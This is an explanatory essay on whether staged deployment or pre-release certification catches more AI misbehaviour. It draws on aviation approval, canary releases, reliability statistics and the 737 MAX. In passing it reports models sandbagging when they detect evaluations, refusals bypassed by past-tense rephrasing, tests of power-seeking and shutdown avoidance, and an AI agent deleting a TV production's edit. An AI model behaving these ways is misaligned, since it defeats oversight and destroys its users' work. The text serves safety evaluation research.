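# Whether staged deployment or pre-release certification catches more AI misbehaviour

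## The two regimes and the kinds of failure they must catch

In pre-release certification, someone uses tests, analysis and documents to decide whether a product meets a stated standard before it enters general use. In staged deployment, the developer releases the product to a growing share of users or uses, and checks the results of each step before taking the next. Aircraft makers rely mainly on certification, large internet services rely mainly on staged deployment, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use elements of both. It is an open question which of the two catches more misbehaviour in AI models. No controlled comparison seems to exist, so the evidence comes from incidents, recall records and a few experiments.

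Airliner approval is a common example of certification. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets out the American rules. The manufacturer submits the design, test reports and calculations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA grants a type certificate once it finds that the design meets the airworthiness rules and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. To show that the aircraft is reliable, the manufacturer must also fly it for at least 300 hours if its turbine engines are of a type new to certified aircraft, and for at least 150 hours in most other cases.

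A software update to a website is the ordinary example of staged deployment. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its engineering guidance, describes the usual first stage, the canary release. Engineers send a small part of the real traffic to the new version, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the two. If the new version's error rate differs too much from the old one's, they pause the release and perform a rollback, which restores the previous version. In Google's worked example, the new version fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to only 5% of traffic reduces the overall failure rate to 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one request in a hundred. The total damage also grows with the detection lag, the time between a failure's first occurrence and someone recognising it. At 1,000 requests a second and a lag of ten minutes, a full release would cause 120,000 failed requests and the canary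 release 6,000.

Most real systems mix the two. An aircraft manufacturer that already holds its certificate must still report engine failures, fires and other listed events to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. US federal regulations (eCFR) also provide for provisional certificates, which let an aircraft with as few as 50 test hours fly within set limits while its maker works towards the full certificate. Google's engineers run a suite of tests on each release before it reaches any user. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes companies that give early access to trusted partners and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) while in-house evaluation continues. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats evaluation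 before and after release as a continuum, which fits these arrangements better than a strict division between the two.

### What a catch requires

Catching a failure means finding it before it causes serious or widespread harm. The failure must occur under observation, a person or an instrument must detect it, and someone must stop or reverse the release in time.

Whether a failure occurs under observation depends on exposure, the number of hours, requests or conversations in which it had a chance to appear. Certification tends to provide too little exposure. Three hundred test hours on a twin-engined airliner amount to 600 engine-hours. When the FAA approves a new airliner early for routes far from any diversion airport, the manufacturer must track problems over the first 250,000 engine-hours of the world fleet, more than 400 times as many. Real traffic supplies exposure faster, but a staged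 release can still get too little. Google warns that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary released at a quiet hour will probably miss them, and that a handful of requests doesn't usefully represent a service whose users make many different kinds of request.

A failure can be hard to recognise even when it is visible. In Google's example, the canary's errors barely show in the error rate for the whole service and stand out only when engineers plot each version separately. The alarm threshold must also be strict enough to stop a bad release without raising so many false alarms that operators start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Certification can miss visible failures too, because an examiner compares results with a standard and may have no reason to look at anything the standard leaves out.

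Certification's clearest advantage is in stopping a faulty system in time. The FAA can withhold a certificate before any airline depends on the aircraft. A developer in the middle of a staged release needs a working way to roll it back. In Google's example of a team without one, the engineers have to find the defect, patch it and release again while users continue to encounter errors.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test shortly before public release does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff). METR wants developers to keep such tests but also to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to monitor that use. Monitored internal deployment can then serve as the first stage of a staged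 release.

### Six classes of failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes failures where a service does not comply with its specification from failures where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. It also separates active faults, which are producing errors, from dormant ones, which are not. A dormant fault is called latent if the conditions that trigger it have not yet occurred. Modern AI requires some further classes of failure, and the examples of these come mostly from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI.

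1. Departure from a written requirement: a web service that should answer every valid request returns errors for a fifth of them.
2. A wrong or missing requirement: a cash machine hands over the banknotes before the card, exactly as its designers specified, and customers walk away without their cards.
3. A rare trigger: a billing program works on every day of the calendar except 29 February.
4. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of the tests and those of real use: a model refuses a harmful request in its usual wording and grants it when the user rephrases it in the past tense.
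5. Slow harm, or harm that no tracked measure records: researchers fine-tune language models to sound warm, the models make errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, and their benchmark scores stay much the same.
6. Behaviour that differs when the system detects a test: a model performs worse in an evaluation of its abilities than it does elsewhere, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

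A single incident can belong to several classes, but the classes are useful because each escapes detection at a different point. Tests written from a requirement are good at finding departures from it but nearly useless for finding errors in the requirement itself, because the test writers worked from the same mistaken document. Finding a failure with a rare trigger takes more exposure, but under distribution shift, more exposure of the old kind does not help. Ten thousand more test questions in the usual wording would not have revealed the past-tense loophole. Real users supply the missing variety, but only if the early users resemble the later ones. As *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* points out, testing before release can miss failures that affect groups absent from the early users or that emerge only after prolonged use, and a short canary release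 among volunteers has the same weakness.

Slow harm that no metric tracks goes unrecognised, even though it occurs openly in thousands of conversations. Staged deployment has no inherent advantage here, because a developer who checks the wrong metrics will approve each step. Behaviour that depends on whether a test is under way prevents testers from observing the failure. It requires evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which developers have begun to measure. Aviation certification has never had to allow for this, because an aircraft cannot tell a test flight from a scheduled one.

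For all six classes, it matters whether the first occurrence can be undone. Staged deployment reveals problems through real failures, which works well when each failure does little harm, as when a web page fails to load and the user tries again. But rolling back the software doesn't reverse the harm already done. For example, Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, had apparently erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server and destroyed months of work.

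The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar limit on staging for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Being able to modify a deployment quickly helps with risks that escalate gradually, but much less with sudden, severe harm that gives no warning. How much a developer can reverse also depends on the step it has taken. Taking a model off a public service ends outsiders' misuse of it through that service, and ending internal use removes the risks of that use, as METR notes. Training is harder to reverse, because once the model exists, a thief may copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, even if the developer never releases it. A developer who publishes the weights cannot recall the copies, so staging by share of users no longer gives it a way to withdraw the model.

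### How a language model differs from conventional software

Programmers write conventional software to do specified things, and they can usually trace a wrong output to a particular piece of code. Developers instead train a language model by adjusting billions or trillions of numerical parameters to optimise a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model trained to predict the next word when its developer wants a product that gives people accurate and helpful information. Later safety training narrows this gap but does not close it. Some protections fail, for instance, when a user writes in a language that was uncommon in the training data.

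This weakens the basis for certification. Several companies publish documents on how their models should behave, but nobody can yet give the quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often demand. A developer may instead offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable, high-impact failures.

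Open-ended inputs are a problem for both regimes. People come to language models with legal questions, code, grief and jokes, and no list of test questions covers them all. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that testing before deployment can identify certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical settings. A medical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this view. Models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

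A canary does not necessarily solve the problem. Google's rule of thumb is that a canary needs more traffic when the requests to a service are less alike, and requests to a language model are extremely varied. Bad answers are also harder to detect than a broken web server, which returns an error code. Dangerous medical advice reaches the user with the same success code as good advice, so someone has to read the answer or build a system that can judge it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, which is meant to test a candidate model on realistic inputs before release by having it respond to real conversations recorded from an earlier model.

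Tools make each failure more dangerous. When a model only writes text, a reader usually has to act on its mistake before it does harm, and the reader may notice in time. An agent with access to a server can carry out the mistake itself within seconds. Even good monitoring will then detect the mistake only after the harm is done, unless some control blocks the action first.

### Why counting catches misleads

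The public record is too incomplete to compare the regimes by counting what each has caught. Developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems found before release and their models' results in internal tests, whereas a failure that reaches the public may produce news stories, lawsuits and an official inquiry. The public therefore sees certification's misses but few of its successes. The same bias affects staged deployment to a lesser degree, since engineers may halt a canary release at 1% of traffic without leaving a public trace.

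Even where the law requires reports, their number doesn't show how often harm occurs, because the total number of uses is missing. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the US Food and Drug Administration warns against using its medical device reports to estimate how often harmful events happen, track changes in that rate, or compare devices. People under-report, nobody verifies that the device caused each event, and the reports don't show how often anyone used the device.

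A large number of faults found before release is also ambiguous, since it may reflect a bad product or thorough testing. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, examined five releases of telephone-exchange software from Ericsson and compared them with two earlier studies of telecommunications software. All three studies measured the share of pre-release faults that lay in modules with no faults after release. In the original study the share was 93% for one release and 77% for the next, so the modules in which testers had found most faults were mostly clean later. The first replication found 13% to 36%, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues found 2% to 26%, which suggests instead that modules with many early faults tended to have many late ones. (They counted as "post-release" only faults found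 in tests at the installation site, before live operation.) One explanation they discuss is that projects put different amounts of effort into review and testing. Because early fault counts are an inconsistent guide to later faults even within one industry, they are unlikely to be a reliable way to rank two regimes across several.

Certification also examines the whole candidate, including its crudest defects, while a canary release can reveal only the defects that remain after earlier tests. The pace of change differs too. Under the eCFR, a manufacturer may not alter an aircraft between showing that it conforms to its design and presenting it for the FAA's tests, unless the FAA agrees otherwise. Google writes its advice for teams that may release twenty times in a day. A good safety record among airliners is therefore weak evidence of how well certification would work for a product that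 its maker changes every few weeks.

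## How much a failure-free test proves

Because fault counts are inconsistent evidence, a developer might prefer to rely on a long test without any failure. Such a test puts an easily calculated upper limit on how often the system fails, but for rare and serious failures that limit is usually far too high to be reassuring.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, where a trial might be a flight hour, a patient or a conversation, and that the trials are independent. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run would take a great deal of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives satisfies

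(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that zero failures in n independent trials put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Drug researchers use the rule routinely. If none of 1,500 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could be as high as 3/1,500, or one patient in 500. The same arithmetic applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If only 60 of those patients were over 80, the rate at that age could be as high as one in 20. These figures are upper limits, so the true rates may be much lower.

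Tests of AI models can easily break the rule's assumptions. A million rewordings of one question are not a million independent trials. Distribution shift and evaluation awareness can make the failure rate in use differ from the rate in the test. The rule also assumes that someone recognises every failure. When a trial reports no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, in how many patients, and for how long.

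### One failure in a billion flight hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show this by testing alone. That would take about 342,000 years with one aircraft flying day and night, or 342 years with a thousand. The 300 hours of flight testing that a new type of turbine engine requires can only support a limit of one failure in 100 hours, which is ten million times the allowed rate.

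The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would still have a probability of about 0.1 of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Manufacturers of physical equipment can get round the problem by combining tests with analysis. The FAA requires them to show that no single failure leads to catastrophe, so they mostly calculate the probability of several failures together. If two parts each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Demonstrating one part's failure rate takes only 300,000 failure-free hours. But the FAA generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient, because its inputs are uncertain.

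The calculation depends on the two parts failing independently. Two computers that run the same program contain the same faults, and the same input can make both fail. In 1993 Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center asked, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, whether any statistical method could overcome this. Their example uses a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a whole ten-hour mission. The average wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years with one test machine and 114 years with 10,000.

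One method Butler and Finelli examined was the reliability growth model, which predicts a program's reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. They fitted one to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

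Another method is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on each output. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million executions, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

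A test also cannot establish that versions are independent enough. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, yet the system would be about 300 times less reliable than if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a target modest enough to test or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they find neither option very appealing.

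Butler and Finelli's arithmetic allows an exception when a system receives few inputs in use and engineers can test it much faster than it operates. For example, a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, needs only 16 days of testing. Language models meet only the second condition. A developer can run thousands of copies at once and get through a million conversations quickly, but the models receive a vast number of inputs in use. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether each output is correct often makes a test slower than real operation. This is a serious difficulty when the output is medical advice.

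### What can supplement testing

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises a prior belief as evidence arrives. If an observer with no prior opinion has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure, they should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving an even chance to a billion more.

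Anyone who claims more than this from a short test is relying on prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude, after a test of only a thousand hours, that there is an even chance of a million failure-free hours must essentially have believed it before the test. They then examine what could justify that belief.

A good record with earlier products helps a little. If a development method has met the target in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

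A mathematical proof can show that a design has a certain property or that a program matches its specification. But the proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Like tests written from a requirement, a proof can therefore miss a mistake in the requirement itself.

A third source of confidence is stepwise improvement, in which engineers make a small change to a trusted design, leave it in service long enough to build up a record, and then make the next change. This is similar to staged deployment. It works when engineers understand how the parts interact well enough to be confident that a change has made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large software systems, reliability eventually levels off because each fix is as likely to do harm as good. Language models are probably a harder case still, since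 further training can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault it was meant to fix.

Combining these kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect it to justify much more. Later work has not solved this problem. Bishop repeats in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that the limits engineers can demonstrate by prior testing are in practice too weak for avionics. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable "are so often wrong", and does not attribute this to dishonesty.

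Littlewood and Strigini also discuss designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, and a test of that length is feasible. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a control outside the model, such as a backup that the agent cannot delete. The developer could then tolerate a failure rate high enough to measure in a test.

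### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Some software is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were from very many copies in operation, and could not have known it beforehand. Use on that scale also shows what kinds of fault survive testing. The classic evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of software failures at IBM.

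Adams examined the failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. He then estimated how often each fault would cause a failure for a single user. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures, which fill the first three columns below. The other two columns apply his rates to a hypothetical product whose early stage runs on 1,000 machines for about five weeks (100 machine-years) and whose full release runs on a million machines for a year.

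| Average time between failures from one fault, for one user | Share of all faults | Share of all failures | Chance that the early stage shows a given fault | Failures a year from that fault after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% | 2% | 200 |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% | 6% | 630 |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% | 18% | 2,000 |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% | 47% | 6,300 |
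| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% | 86% | 20,000 |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% | over 99% | 63,000 |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% | almost 100% | 200,000 |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% | almost 100% | 630,000 |

A third of the faults would each cause a given user a failure only once in 5,000 years. The two rarest groups together make up 61.6% of the faults and cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent groups make up 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The share of faults in the rarest group was similar across the nine products, ranging from 31.2% to 34.3%.

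Staged deployment suits most software because the few faults behind most failures are almost certain to appear in even a modest early stage. Once engineers have fixed them, users will find the product much more reliable. Adams reached a similar conclusion about maintenance, finding that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing a relatively small number of frequent faults, which users met early in a product's life.

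The same stage would miss nearly all of the rarest faults, each of which would then cause about 200 failures a year among a million machines. Those failures are trivial if the program just crashes and restarts, but if each one could kill someone, the developer has missed the faults that matter most. Cobb and Mills calculate that tests drawn at random from expected use improve the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to run every path through the code. That comparison treats all failures as equally bad. For a rare and severe failure, testing directly for the suspected fault may be a better use of effort.

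Longer testing brings diminishing returns because, as Adams's figures suggest, testers find the frequent faults first and take ever longer to find the rest. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with data from a command and control system, in which total test running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* uses a later model to suggest that testing would probably have to continue for more than half of a system's useful life to find even a third of its errors.

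According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from attempts to fix earlier ones. A clean record from before a repair is therefore little evidence about any new fault in the repair, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time. A developer who patches a model between stages and immediately releases it to more users has less evidence about the patched model than if every conversation so far had been with that version.

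### One failure in ten million conversations

The same reasoning applies to a language model, with conversations in place of machine-years. Imagine a model that gives a seriously dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10 million, at random. Before release, its developer tests it on a million realistic conversations. The chance that the failure appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

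So the model has about a 90% chance of passing. The developer can then conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is probably below three in a million. That is true but not very reassuring, because if the model handled a billion conversations a day, a rate of three in a million would mean 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The actual number would be about 100.

An early stage of 10 million conversations has a 63% chance of showing the failure, and a stage of 30 million has a 95% chance. After a full release at a billion conversations a day, the first case would occur after about 15 minutes on average. The staged release is more likely than the test to catch the failure, but only because it includes more conversations. A developer who could afford to simulate 30 million equally realistic conversations before release would have the same 95% chance without exposing any users to the failure.

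These figures assume perfect detection. If the developer's detector recognises only half of the cases, the rate of recognisable failures is one in 20 million. The chance of noticing the problem falls to 4.9% in the million-conversation test and to 39% in the stage of 10 million, and the developer needs 60 million conversations for a 95% chance. After full release, the detector finds about 50 cases a day and misses another 50. If it always misses one kind of case, such as dangerous answers in a language it handles badly, more traffic won't help it find those cases.

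False alarms are a further problem. If the detector also flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, the stage of 10 million conversations produces about 100 false alarms and, on average, half a recognised true case, and someone has to read every flagged conversation. Comparing the overall error rates of the old and new versions would not replace this review, because a difference of one in 10 million would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary noise of a canary comparison.

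Real failures are also rarely spread evenly across conversations. The same overall rate could come from a failure that occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations on a subject that only one user in 10,000 raises. A tester who suspects that subject needs just 3,000 conversations about it for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 30 million under random sampling. This is the best case for certification, but it depends on someone thinking of the right subject, whereas a staged release only needs early users who happen to raise it.

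### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A test that records only whether each answer was good or bad discards useful information, because some of the good answers may have been close calls. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their method relies on language models usually picking their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal nine hundred times and a harmful answer once.

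They call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Draw a small sample of queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability of each. This may mean sampling many answers to the same query or, where the behaviour is one specific answer, calculating its probability directly from the model.
2. Rank the queries and keep the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. These form the tail of the distribution, where most of the risk lies.
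3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect that the points will lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. To forecast the worst query among 100,000, read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

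Suppose that the top one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the top one in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, for a tenfold increase in queries. If the straight line holds, it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 for the top query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the top query in 100,000. Those are elicitation probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. So even if every query in a test almost always drew a refusal, extrapolating from the results can predict that a larger deployment will include a query that succeeds about once in 50 attempts.

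The forecasts can also cover a whole deployment. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a bad answer.

The researchers tested the method on misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making the substance. For misaligned actions, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They then recorded how a model given those instructions answered multiple-choice questions that tested whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy its own weights elsewhere. For both, they made a forecast from 100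 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the results from a much larger set.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the misuse settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. This difference matters for safety because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

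Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is a poor proxy for harmful advice in general. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a key term from the instructions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts. On the multiple-choice questions, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had made that choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect how it behaves in open-ended use.

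The larger sets were at most a thousand times bigger than the tests. Checking forecasts for millions or billions of queries would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend further but have not shown it. A developer who tests a model on a million conversations and then serves a billion a day for a year is extrapolating by a factor of 365,000.

The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so the line gives no information about kinds of query that were absent from the sample. Attackers adapt their queries to whatever the model refuses, and users give new models tasks that older ones could not do. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or from a small trial release, which brings the sample closer to real use, although past usage still comes from conversations with an older model. They also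 propose that the developer repeat the forecast during deployment, tracking the highest elicitation probabilities among current queries to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. An early stage could then provide a forecast for the next one, but the forecast would hold only if the next group of users asked for much the same things.

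## Certified flight software: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320 recall

Test flights cannot show that flight software meets the one-in-a-billion target, so regulators examine how the maker specified, wrote and tested it. The Boeing 737 MAX still entered service with software that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. An Airbus A320 update also entered service, and Airbus had to withdraw it from thousands of aircraft in November 2025.

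### How flight software earns approval

The maker begins with a hazard assessment. Its engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if a function failed or acted at the wrong moment, and grade the worst effect. The grade sets how rare the failure must be. A "major" failure is one that significantly adds to the crew's work, and the FAA accepts it no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. It accepts a "hazardous" failure no more than about once in 10 million flight hours.

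The grade also decides how strictly engineers must check the software involved. DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that American and European regulators accept, defines five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
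| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | No set share of the code |

Software at a higher DO-178C level gets more checking, and people other than the developers do more of it. The standard does not assign a failure rate to any level.

Engineers then break the system's requirements down into detailed software requirements, and link each of these to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can follow the links in both directions to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that has no corresponding requirement. This tracing and the tests that go with it are good at finding departures from written requirements. Engineers also have to test abnormal inputs, such as values outside the expected range, which exposes some faults with rare triggers.

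The last column of the table describes structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a program should push an aircraft's nose down when three conditions hold: the flaps are up, the autopilot is off, and a sensor reports that the nose is too high. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for level A. In one test all three conditions are true and the program acts, and in each of the other three a different condition is false and the program does nothing. Together the tests show that every condition affects the result. If some code never runs during the tests, either the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

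Structural coverage only measures code that exists, so the four tests still give full coverage if nobody wrote a check on whether the sensor is working. The hazard assessment is the main chance to notice such an omission, and it depends on people imagining the right failure and judging its effects correctly. Engineers must also use it to anticipate distribution shift, such as pilots who react more slowly than the test pilots did.

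### What the incident record shows

Prokop's NASA paper, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, categorizes 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nearly all in aerospace. Only ten (18%) involved conventional programming mistakes, and none came from a faulty compiler, operating system or programming language. Extra code could have prevented 22 (40%), but nobody had written it, usually because a requirement was missing or nobody had foreseen the situation. Prokop judged nine (16%) to be "unknown-unknowns", which the engineers could not reasonably have discovered beforehand.

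In 47 of the 55 incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. Wrong output is harder to detect because a simple timer can detect that a computer has stopped, but not that its output is wrong.

These figures apply only loosely to certified airliners. About 70% of the incidents involved spacecraft and launch vehicles, which DO-178C does not govern. The list includes only three airliners in service: an Airbus A330 in 2008, a Tupolev Tu-204 in 2012, and the 737 MAX. Prokop attributed all three to missing code rather than a programming mistake. On the A330, two false spikes in a sensor's readings, about 1.2 seconds apart, led the flight computers to command a dive that injured more than 100 people, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC.

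The small share of coding mistakes may reflect certification's success, because tests remove many of them before the aircraft flies, though an incident list cannot show how many. Prokop also judged the incidents in hindsight, when missing code is much easier to identify. Even so, the pattern fits what the certification steps can find. Prokop recommends setting aside some testing for unusual conditions and unexpected inputs, which may expose missing code.

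### The 737 MAX before its first passengers

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, the engines tended to push the nose up, and the controls no longer felt as the FAA's handling rules required. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was high.

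The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described MCAS in a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the system's safety assessment. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement and the measured angle of attack was still high, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

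The original design of MCAS was less dangerous. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that this version moved the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was pulling a high g-force. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor could then activate it.

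Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), which investigated the first crash, found that this grade relied on pilots responding correctly within three seconds. Boeing had tested the failure in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the faulty sensor, which would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The NTSB concluded that the test pilots had therefore faced a simpler problem than an airline crew would.

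The grade mattered because the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not prohibit relying on a single sensor when the failure was graded only "major". Once the requirement specified one sensor, software that used one sensor met the requirement. A tester could feed in a high angle-of-attack reading, see the stabiliser move, and record a pass. More tests of the same kind would have given the same result, since none would have checked whether the reading was accurate.

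Prokop lists the 737 MAX among the unknown-unknowns, but the House committee's evidence indicates that the danger was discoverable before certification and that some people at Boeing came close to discovering it. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

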